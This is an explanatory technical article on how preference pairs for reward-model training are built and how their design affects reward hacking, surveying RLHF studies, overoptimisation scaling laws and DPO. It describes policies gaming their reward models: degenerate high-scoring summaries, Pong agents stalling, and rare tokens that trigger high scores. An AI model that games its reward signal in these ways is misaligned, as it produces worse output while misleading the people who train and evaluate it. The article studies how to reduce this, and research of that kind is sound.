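# Building preference pairs for reward-model training, and their effect on reward hacking

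## How a reward model learns from pairs, and how a policy exploits it

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but not necessarily to answer well. Developers often address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its scores then guide further training of the language model, which is called the policy. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

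A reward model's score only approximates what people want. A policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that score higher but are no better, or are worse, which is called reward hacking. One possible remedy is to change how the preference pairs are built, including which responses go into them, who labels them, how far apart the two responses should be, and when to collect new pairs. Much of the evidence on whether better pairs make a reward model harder to exploit comes from tests milder than a full reinforcement-learning run.

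### From samples to a trained policy

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, illustrates the whole pipeline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors to get a starting policy. They then sampled several responses to each prompt and had about 40 contractors rank them. (A ranking of four responses contains six pairs.) They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps towards responses that the reward model scores higher.

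The reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so only the reward model scored what the policy produced. This worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But most of the comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the reward model learned mostly from a different population of responses than the one it later scored.

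Many tasks no longer need a preference reward model, because a program can run code against tests or check a final number, and another language model can grade a response against a written rubric. Preference models are still used for qualities that nobody can write a check for, like tone or the general helpfulness of a chat reply. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert says that most preference tuning uses the kind of reward model described here. He treats models trained on correct-or-incorrect labels as a relatively niche alternative for reasoning tasks.

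### How the first studies collected their pairs

Before the method was applied to chatbots, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on Atari games and simulated robots, with pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. A contractor could choose a clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The study kept equal pairs in the data, with the label split evenly between the two clips, and discarded pairs the contractor declined to compare.

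In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent contractors the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. The results were mixed, and in some tasks this method did worse than random selection. The timing of collection had a clearer effect. When they gathered all the pairs at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long volleys.

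Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved from clips to text and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained their first reward model on 10,790 labels. Half of those pairs contained a human-written summary and one from a supervised model, and the rest contained two summaries from that model. Later rounds added samples from newer policies, including more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. The researchers admit they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time.

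The labels were also noisy, with two labellers agreeing on 72% of the training comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that removing them generally lowered the reward model's accuracy.

### What one pair contributes to training

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and it resembles the Elo system for chess ratings. Give each response $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and suppose that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Strengths must be positive and scores need not be, so write $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

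$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

In a reward model, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. As Lambert describes the standard design, it is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the internal state at the last token into a single number. Call the chosen response $y_c$, the rejected one $y_r$, and the difference of their scores the margin, $m = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$. Training maximises the probability that the model gives to the labels people actually supplied, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the average of

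$$L = -\log \sigma(m).$$

The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores in a pair. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no margin, so the loss stays the same. The pairs therefore determine score differences within a prompt but not the overall level of that prompt's scores. If a cooking answer scores 3 and a legal answer scores 1, that is no evidence that the cooking answer is better. Researchers often set an overall level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

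How hard does a pair pull on the parameters? Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The factor in front, $1-\sigma(m)$, is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong order, and it scales the step.

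| Margin $m$ | Probability given to the label, $\sigma(m)$ | Gradient weight, $1-\sigma(m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A pair at margin 4 has about one twenty-eighth of the weight of a pair at margin 0, where the model cannot order the two answers. So a dataset full of easy comparisons, such as a good answer against gibberish, soon stops changing the model, however large it is.

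The pairs with the largest weight are not necessarily the best ones. If the two responses are nearly identical, the weight is close to 0.5, but the two terms in the bracket almost cancel, so the pair barely changes the model. The largest weights go to pairs that the model confidently orders against the label, and once the model is good, mislabelled pairs end up in this group. A wrong label at margin −4 pushes the model in the wrong direction with weight 0.98. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the predicted probability $0.9\,\sigma(m)+0.05$ and reduces that weight to about 0.24.

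When judges disagree about a pair, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a finite margin. If 80% prefer the first response, that margin is about 1.39, where $\sigma(m)=0.8$. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which doesn't show whether 80% or 100% of judges would agree with it, so the loss keeps pushing the margin up.

### Reward hacking as a search

Preference pairs constrain a reward model's scores on the responses they contain. Its scores on all other responses are extrapolations, and there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset can hold. Stiennon and colleagues looked for bad extrapolations by hand. They took human-written summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added the question "What should I do?" to the end of each. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary above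 the altered one only 34% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 75% of the time, but it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The training summaries came from people and ordinary policies, so probably few pairs differed in these particular ways.

Errors of this kind do little harm while the reward model scores ordinary text. They matter much more when a policy is optimised against it, because that training amounts to a search for high scores, and a response can score high either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. PPO makes both kinds of response more likely. If an odd phrase raises the score and the preference pairs did not correct for this, the policy will produce the phrase more often, and the next round of updates will start from that changed policy.

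To limit this exploitation, researchers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence. For each response sampled from the trained policy, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting one, then average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward, partly to keep the policy's summaries similar to those on which the reward model had trained.

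They also trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference fell while the reward model still predicted gains, and eventually the model's predictions were anti-correlated with human preference. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The over-optimised policy's summaries are barely English. One, of a post by a 28-year-old who would like to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of quite different posts repeat the same misspelled stock phrases and end in "pls halp".

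Most cases of reward hacking are harder to notice. *Lecture 9*, on the website of Lambert's textbook, describes a typical run that looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, even as outside evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to trigger a high score.

### Measuring the damage against a gold model

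Measuring how true quality changes with optimisation takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as chosen, and held out a tenth of the pairs for validation. On the rest they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of these supplied a proxy reward, the score that the policy optimises. The gold model could then score any response without human judgements.

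They optimised the proxy in two ways. One was PPO with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-N sampling, which involves no training: draw N responses from the starting policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-N has a convenient property, which is that its KL divergence can be worked out on paper. Rank all possible responses by score, so that a random draw has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

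$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. For N = 1,000 it is about 5.9, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. The final PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues were at 14 and 18 nats, which would take millions of samples to reach with best-of-N.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and gold reward measured from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

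$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both methods, $\alpha$ is the early gain and $\beta$ is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it, but the values of these coefficients differ between the methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using runs with N up to 1,000, then predicted the result at 60,000 and checked it. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked higher and at a larger $d$.

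Independent noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but would not make it fall. Suppose the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy would still raise the gold score, by half as much as the proxy if the two variances were equal. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses outside the training distribution, where a pattern that held in the pairs, such as longer answers being better, no longer holds. This makes the choice of pairs look like a promising way to reduce the decline, since the pairs determine the training distribution.

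They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, whatever the model's size. Beyond that threshold, more pairs gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many fresh pairs helped substantially, but going over the same pairs four times made no difference. In their setup, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They calculated that splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, and training a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, but they did not test the assumptions behind this formula.

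KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so 10 nats under one method are not equivalent to 10 nats under the other. Best-of-64 reaches only 3.2 nats, so it is a mild test of a reward model. The gold reward is also the output of a GPT-3-era model related to the proxies it scores, so the experiment cannot reveal errors that the gold and proxy models share.

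Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of pairs, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the data from 600 to 300,000 pairs. The highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach, with N up to 8,192, grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of pairs. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. The trend held when label noise reversed a third of the comparisons.

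In the model of Aouad and colleagues, M pairs contain at most 2M responses and carry no information about any other response. The best possible choice is therefore the top one of 2M random draws, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. On the fitted curve, going from 300,000 pairs to 600,000 would add less than a tenth of the gain from going from 600 to 300,000. But the theorem assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, and the experiment also paired random samples. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, human labels and actual policy training to future work.

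### Training on pairs without a reward model

Many studies of preference pairs never train a reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which follows from the algebra above. Take the KL-penalised objective: maximise the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Its exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its reward,

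$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve for the reward and it becomes $\lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

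$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO takes little compute because it needs neither a second network nor sampling during training, which is why it is popular for testing pair-building methods. It is still prone to over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. They found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic.

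A DPO result, though, is only indirect evidence about reward models. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and has no separate reward score for the policy to optimize. A set of pairs may do well under DPO simply because its chosen responses are good ones to make more likely. A reward model trained on the same pairs could still overrate a response that appears in none of them, and only a search for high-scoring responses would reveal it.

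## Choosing where the responses and labels come from

The two responses in a preference pair can come from the policy that the reward model will later score, from that policy's earlier checkpoints, from other models, or from a model told to answer well or badly. The label can come from a person, a language model acting as judge, or a program. Some ways of producing responses also determine the label, which saves money but makes mistakes harder to spot.

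### Sources of responses

A response is on-policy if the policy being trained generated it, and off-policy if it came from any other source. To collect on-policy pairs, a developer samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy and chooses which to pair. West-of-N, for example, pairs the best and worst of N responses. Sampling is easy, but the responses need new labels because no existing dataset contains them. The reward model then trains on the kind of text it will score, at least until training changes the policy. It also cannot rank the two responses by their source, since both came from the same policy. However, on-policy data leaves out anything the policy never does, so if every sample contains the same mistake, no pair includes a response without it.

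Sampling from earlier checkpoints takes about as much compute and gives a wider range of quality. Stiennon and colleagues mixed samples from several generations of policy. But if later checkpoints also produce longer answers or open with a stock phrase, those features will correlate with the chosen label, and the reward model may learn to reward them.

Other models offer the widest range of responses, which a developer can collect once and reuse for years. But the reward model may learn to recognise which model wrote a response. Suppose a strong model wrote every chosen response in a dataset and a weak model wrote every rejected one. A reward model could then rank each pair by detecting the strong model's style, without checking either answer against the prompt, and it would still be very accurate on held-out pairs from the same two models. In reinforcement learning, however, every response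 comes from the policy, so detecting which model wrote it no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and the policy can raise its score by copying the strong model's mannerisms.

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) examined language models fine-tuned to judge responses. GPT-4 had written most of the preferred responses in those judges' training data, and its answers tend to be long. Park and colleagues suspect this is why many of the judges did badly on test cases where the longer answer was wrong.

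### Contrasting prompts

A developer can also tell a model how good its answer should be. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) wrote two versions of each prompt. Both ended with a cue for the assistant's reply and a short note in brackets describing the reply as harmless in one version and harmful in the other. The same model answered both, and the answer to the harmless version automatically became the chosen response, so each pair required two generations and no labelling.

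The main alternative at the time was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model samples two answers to one ordinary prompt and a language model judges which is better. Yang and colleagues argue that the two samples are often about equally good, so the judge's preference is mostly noise. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about somebody. Both RLAIF samples go along with the plan, and the judge gives one a 58% chance of being better. With contrasting prompts, one answer calls the plan a bad idea and the other urges the user to go ahead.

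The two prompts need to match in everything except the intended difference. If the positive prompt asked for "a careful, well-organised, harmless reply" and the negative one for "a harmful reply", the chosen label would also be associated with good organisation. Yang and colleagues found that similar wording often mattered more than a strong contrast.

They built pairs with two sizes of the LLaMA model, trained reward models on the pairs, and used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy in every case. They checked the reward models against 2,000 human comparisons per task and asked GPT-4 to compare the final policies.

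| Test | Pairs from the 7B model | Pairs from the 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy on harmlessness, RLCD / RLAIF | 52.4% / 35.6% | 55.9% / 45.7% |
| Reward-model accuracy on helpfulness, RLCD / RLAIF | 64.4% / 60.6% | 66.7% / 66.2% |
| GPT-4 prefers the RLCD policy on harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 prefers the RLCD policy on helpfulness | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 prefers the RLCD policy on story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% |

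RLCD's advantage was large with the small model and mostly gone with the larger one, although human raters still scored RLCD as equal or slightly better at 30B. Another experiment suggests the gap shrank because the larger model was a better judge. Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting responses but had a judge relabel them. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels 86% of the time on harmlessness. With the 30B model, this fell to 54.6%, and the policy trained on the relabelled pairs did better on story outlines. Labelling by prompt made sense when the available judge was poor, but today's judges are far better than a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA.

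These results come from full reinforcement learning and show which policy gave better answers, but they do not measure over-optimisation. They also suggest that held-out accuracy is a weak guide to policy quality, since a reward model that scored barely above chance on harmlessness produced a clearly better policy.

The positive prompt may not produce the better answer, because a model may ignore the instruction or do well by chance under the negative prompt. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and adds a check in which the model scores its own responses using a contrasting pair of prompts.

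### Stronger models against weaker ones

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, labeled responses according to which model wrote them. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually gives a better answer. They collected five responses to each of 10,000 prompts and ranked them in the same order every time. The response from a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA with three carefully written example conversations ranked first, and the response from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with one ordinary example ranked last.

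The assumption often fails for an individual pair, so they filtered the pairs in two ways. The first filter removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know", and kept a pair only if the chosen response was longer than the rejected one or not much shorter than the average for that prompt. The second used another reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept a pair only if this model scored the chosen response higher. About 13,000 pairs remained.

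On human comparisons of helpfulness, the resulting reward model reached 65.2% accuracy. Training on 11,738 human-labelled pairs gave the same accuracy, and training on 43,835 gave 71.8%. Always picking the longer response scored 59.4%. Without the phrase-and-length filter, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 55.5%, so training on the raw strength labels did worse than choosing by length. Kim and colleagues argue that their filter keeps the reward model from learning length bias, because the model beats the longer-is-better rule. But beating that rule shows only that the model learned something besides length, and it could still overrate long answers.

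A further test showed how easily the ordering can be wrong. GPT-4 compared several of the source models with the same rival, giving 160 verdicts on each. The 7-billion-parameter model with the carefully written examples won 52 times, while the 30-billion-parameter model with five ordinary examples won only 39 times. Labels based on size alone would have ranked the larger model's responses above the smaller one's.

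The reward model was still good enough to train a policy with. After PPO, human raters preferred the new policy to its supervised starting point in 37.5% of comparisons and called 36.3% ties. However, the policy got worse on two standard tests of knowledge and word prediction.

### Giving the stronger model the wrong question

If strong models usually write the chosen responses, a reward model can learn to reward their style instead of quality. Park and colleagues therefore built pairs in which the stronger model wrote the rejected response. They had GPT-4 rewrite an instruction into a similar one with a different correct answer, then answer the rewritten version. The answer to the original instruction came from a weaker source, either GPT-3.5 or the reference answers in an existing dataset. The pair uses the original instruction as its prompt, so the weaker source's answer is chosen and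 GPT-4's is rejected, even though GPT-4's is usually more detailed and better written.

A small calculation shows why such pairs are harder. Suppose the margin on a pair is the sum of two parts, $q$ for answering the prompt and $s$ for polish. In an ordinary pair the strong model's response is ahead on both, so the margin is $q+s$. In a reversed pair it is $q-s$. Take a reward model that mostly follows style, with $q=1$ and $s=3$. Its margins are 4 and −2, which give gradient weights of 0.02 and 0.88. The ordinary pair teaches it almost nothing, and the reversed pair pushes $s$ down hard. With equal numbers of both kinds and $q$ held fixed, the average loss is

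$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(q+s)-\log\sigma(q-s)\big].$$

This expression is convex and symmetric about $s=0$, so its minimum is there. If most pairs are reversed, the minimum moves below zero and the reward model penalises polish. Park and colleagues warn of this opposite bias and say their data should only supplement other pairs.

Their full set had 8,504 pairs. About a third were off-topic pairs, and in the rest GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus had written a response with a deliberate error, such as a false fact or a missing part. They discarded every pair that two existing judges both got right. Adding the set to a reward model's training, and then averaging the new weights with the old, raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known answers, from 85.8% to 89.8%. Accuracy on the "Chat Hard" part rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%.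 On a small handmade test of biases, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 82.4% for cases with a misleadingly long answer, but fell from 91.7% to 58.3% for cases where the wrong answer repeated familiar knowledge.

In an ablation on a judge that reads both responses and names the better one, removing the off-topic pairs cut accuracy from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that a response has not followed the instruction. Accuracy on two other tests barely changed. Part of LLMBar is built the same way as the off-topic pairs, so some of that drop probably comes from no longer training the judge on the test's own format. Removing the deliberate errors lowered accuracy by three to five points on all three tests. None of these experiments trained a policy.

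Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used the idea in a full pipeline for Nvidia's reasoning models. The original DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each prompt to be slightly off-topic. The newer, stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 supplied the bad response by answering the rewritten prompt, and the original DeepSeek-V3 supplied the good one. Wang and colleagues also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but this failed, although it had worked in Park and colleagues' experiments. The generated pairs made up a little under half of the final 82,000, and the other 46,000 or so were human-labelled.

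Their 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 95.2% on RewardBench, and reinforcement learning against it improved the policies on nearly every benchmark. The ablations changed the reward model's base language model but not the data, so how much the reversed pairs contributed is unknown. The ablations do suggest a limit to the method, because smaller reward models were influenced more by style than the 72-billion-parameter one, and the scores of policies trained against them fell more when the benchmark corrected for style.

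### Labels from people and from judges

Human labels are slow and expensive, and people often disagree, as Stiennon and colleagues found. Labels that record how strongly people prefer a response can help remove the least certain pairs. One of the human datasets in *Nemotron-Cascade* records preferences on a scale from −3 to 3, and Wang and colleagues dropped the roughly 4,000 pairs with a score of 0.

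A language model can label many more pairs, but its verdict can depend on things unrelated to quality. When Park and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, GPT-4o gave the same verdict 86% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did so 65% of the time. On their handmade test cases for bias, GPT-4o was right 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. A reward model trained on such labels will learn the judge's errors, and if the judge tends to favour one generator's style, the reward model will again learn to recognise which generator wrote a response.

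Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes the effect of position. Another precaution is to keep a label only if two judges independently agree on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) did this with two language models for the factual part of its new benchmark. Requiring agreement filters out random errors, but not mistakes that both judges make.

Programs are immune to flattery and give the same verdict every time, but they check only what somebody wrote them to check.

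### Pairs from test results

Code is the clearest case, because a program either passes a test or fails it. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started with 124,000 programming questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question and wrote about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger coding model wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers deleted every test that solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left, which left 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests.

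They sampled 16 programs per question and ran the tests. With $s_i$ as the share of tests that program $i$ passes, $i$ became the chosen response over $j$ if

$$s_i > 0.8,\qquad s_i > s_j + 0.4,\qquad s_j > 0.$$

The first two conditions require one program to be mostly right and clearly better than the other. The third excludes programs that fail every test, because these failures often came from a small syntax error or a missing software package. The rule yielded about 300,000 pairs.

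*CodeScaler* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which a chosen program must pass every test and a program that fails any test counts as negative. It also tries a looser version, in which passing more than 70% of the tests is enough to count as positive. Suppose there are 20 tests and five programs, which pass 20, 18, 13, 6 and 0 of them. The three rules allow different pairs:

| Rule | Pairs, by number of tests passed |
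|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 20 over 6; 18 over 6 |
| *CodeScaler*, all tests | 20 over each of 18, 13, 6 and 0 |
| *CodeScaler*, above 70% | 20 and 18, each over 13, 6 and 0 |

The strict rule labels the program that passes 18 tests as rejected, while the loose rule labels it as chosen. In *CodeScaler*, the strict rule did better in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. *CodeScaler* explains that a program which passes most of the tests may still contain a logical error, so calling it good adds wrong labels. The comparison leaves out the wide gap that Zeng and colleagues require, so it does not directly test their rule.

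The quality of the tests also mattered. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the step that deletes bad tests, the average best-of-16 score on coding benchmarks fell from 47.7 to 45.2 with programs from Llama 3.1 8B, and from 57.6 to 56.6 with programs from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Using each model's single most likely answer instead gave scores of 40.9 and 55.2, respectively.

Reinforcement learning gave smaller gains. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which had written the programs in the pairs, against the reward model raised its average score from 55.2 to 55.3. Using the test results directly as the reward raised it to 55.9. The gap between the two rewards was wider when training started from the base version of the same model, before instruction tuning. Its average rose from 44.4 to 49.1 with the reward model and to 52.3 with the tests, and scores on several of the harder benchmarks fell with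 the reward model. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking. The base model's programs probably also differed from those in the pairs, which would have made the reward model's scores less reliable.

Reward models are useful for code because most real software tasks lack good tests, and because tests only show whether a program passes, so they cannot rank two programs that both pass. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for agents that fix problems in real code repositories. The team collected complete records of attempts from two families of models, Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4, and labelled each attempt by running the tests. They trained the reward model on single attempts rather than pairs. It predicts yes or no for each attempt, and the probability of yes is the score.

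This makes the mix of good and bad attempts a design choice. The mix can't be varied in the same way when every pair contains one of each. With the total number of attempts fixed, a ratio of two successes to one failure worked best overall. On attempts by the smaller Qwen3-Coder, changing the ratio to one success per eight failures lowered the success rate of best-of-32 selection only slightly, from 62.0% to 60.2%, but raised the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 0.08 to 0.35.

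Reward models that perform similarly in best-of-N selection can affect training differently. Shum and colleagues had two early reward models that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one supported steady reinforcement learning and the other made training collapse. The model that caused the collapse was worse at separating successful from failed attempts across the whole range, and its scores were about three times further from the true success rates. Best-of-N selection needs only the top-ranked answer to be right, whereas a policy in training learns from the scores of all its attempts, including near misses.

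### Scoring tool calls by rule

Some tasks have a reference answer but allow partial credit. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built pairs for ToolRM, a reward model that judges how well an assistant uses outside tools such as a flight-booking service. They took conversations from seven public datasets, cut each off before an assistant message, and used the original message as the reference. Five models from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families then wrote their own versions of that message.

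A rule scores each version from 0 to 1. A version gets 0 if it makes a different number of tool calls from the reference or repeats an identical call. Otherwise, the rule matches each reference call with the most similar call to the same tool. Similarity is the number of identical arguments divided by the number of distinct argument names in the two calls. If the reference books a flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May, a call with the wrong date matches two of the three arguments and scores 0.67. A call that gets all three right but adds a seat class scores 0.75. The final score is the average over all the reference calls.

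Li and colleagues discarded conversations in which every version scored 1, because there was nothing to compare, and those in which no version scored 1, because the reference was probably faulty. Any two remaining versions with different scores could form a pair. They picked 30,000 of these pairs, favouring complex tasks and balancing the datasets and the sizes of the score gap. An obvious flaw in the scoring rule is that an assistant gets 0 if it reaches the same result as the reference with two calls instead of one.

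In early ToolRM experiments, a model trained to predict the rule's score for a single response learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did badly on unfamiliar tasks. ToolRM instead reads two responses, reasons about them and picks one, with their order swapped at random in half the cases. It was up to 14 percentage points more accurate on held-out comparisons than the Qwen3 models it started from, and it also helped in best-of-N selection.

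### Matching the pairs and the reward model to the policy

On-policy pairs seem the natural choice for a reward model that will score the policy's own text, but the most direct comparison of on-policy and off-policy pairs tested DPO rather than a reward model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same prompts and automatic labeller for both, so only the source of the responses changed. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers, after correcting for length.

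| Model | Before training | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

On-policy pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they improved Zephyr less than half as much and made Phi-2 worse. The order of training also mattered. After a first round on off-policy pairs, a second round on on-policy pairs brought Zephyr to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second off-policy round. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and later gains more from high-quality responses, which it can by then write itself.

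This may not apply to reward models. A weak policy's own samples give DPO few good responses to train toward, but a reward model only has to rank responses, and it can still learn from two mediocre answers which mistakes are worse.

Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models by using each one in PPO to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family that had gone through supervised training only. The policy started at an average of 54.1 over nine benchmarks. Most decent reward models raised it to about 60, the level that DPO reaches on the same preference data, even though their accuracy on *RewardBench 2* ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. Results dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The drop was larger when the reward model started from a different model than the policy, and some of the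 most accurate reward models failed for this reason.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu policy descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training, yet reward models built on the first worked poorly when used to train the second with PPO. Best-of-16 selection did not have this problem, and benchmark accuracy and selection results had a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a leading reward model's recipe to train their own reward model from their policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished one. They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so their scores reflect how far a policy could improve and would not show a later collapse.

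The policy and the reward model evidently don't need to start from the same base model. The *Nemotron-Cascade* policies were trained from Qwen3 base models and their reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, yet training still worked without a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues did take the training prompts from the reward model's training data, because they had found that unfamiliar prompts could make training unstable or cause it to collapse. They also found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better, so the reward model's size may have made up for the difference in base models.

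## Picking a pair out of N samples

Sampling from the policy takes little compute, so a developer can draw many responses to a prompt and then choose two to pair. The simplest rule is to draw two and label the better one as chosen. Under two other common rules, the developer draws N responses and labels the best as chosen. The rejected response is a random one of the rest under "best against random" and the worst one under "best against worst". With N = 2, all three rules give the same pair.

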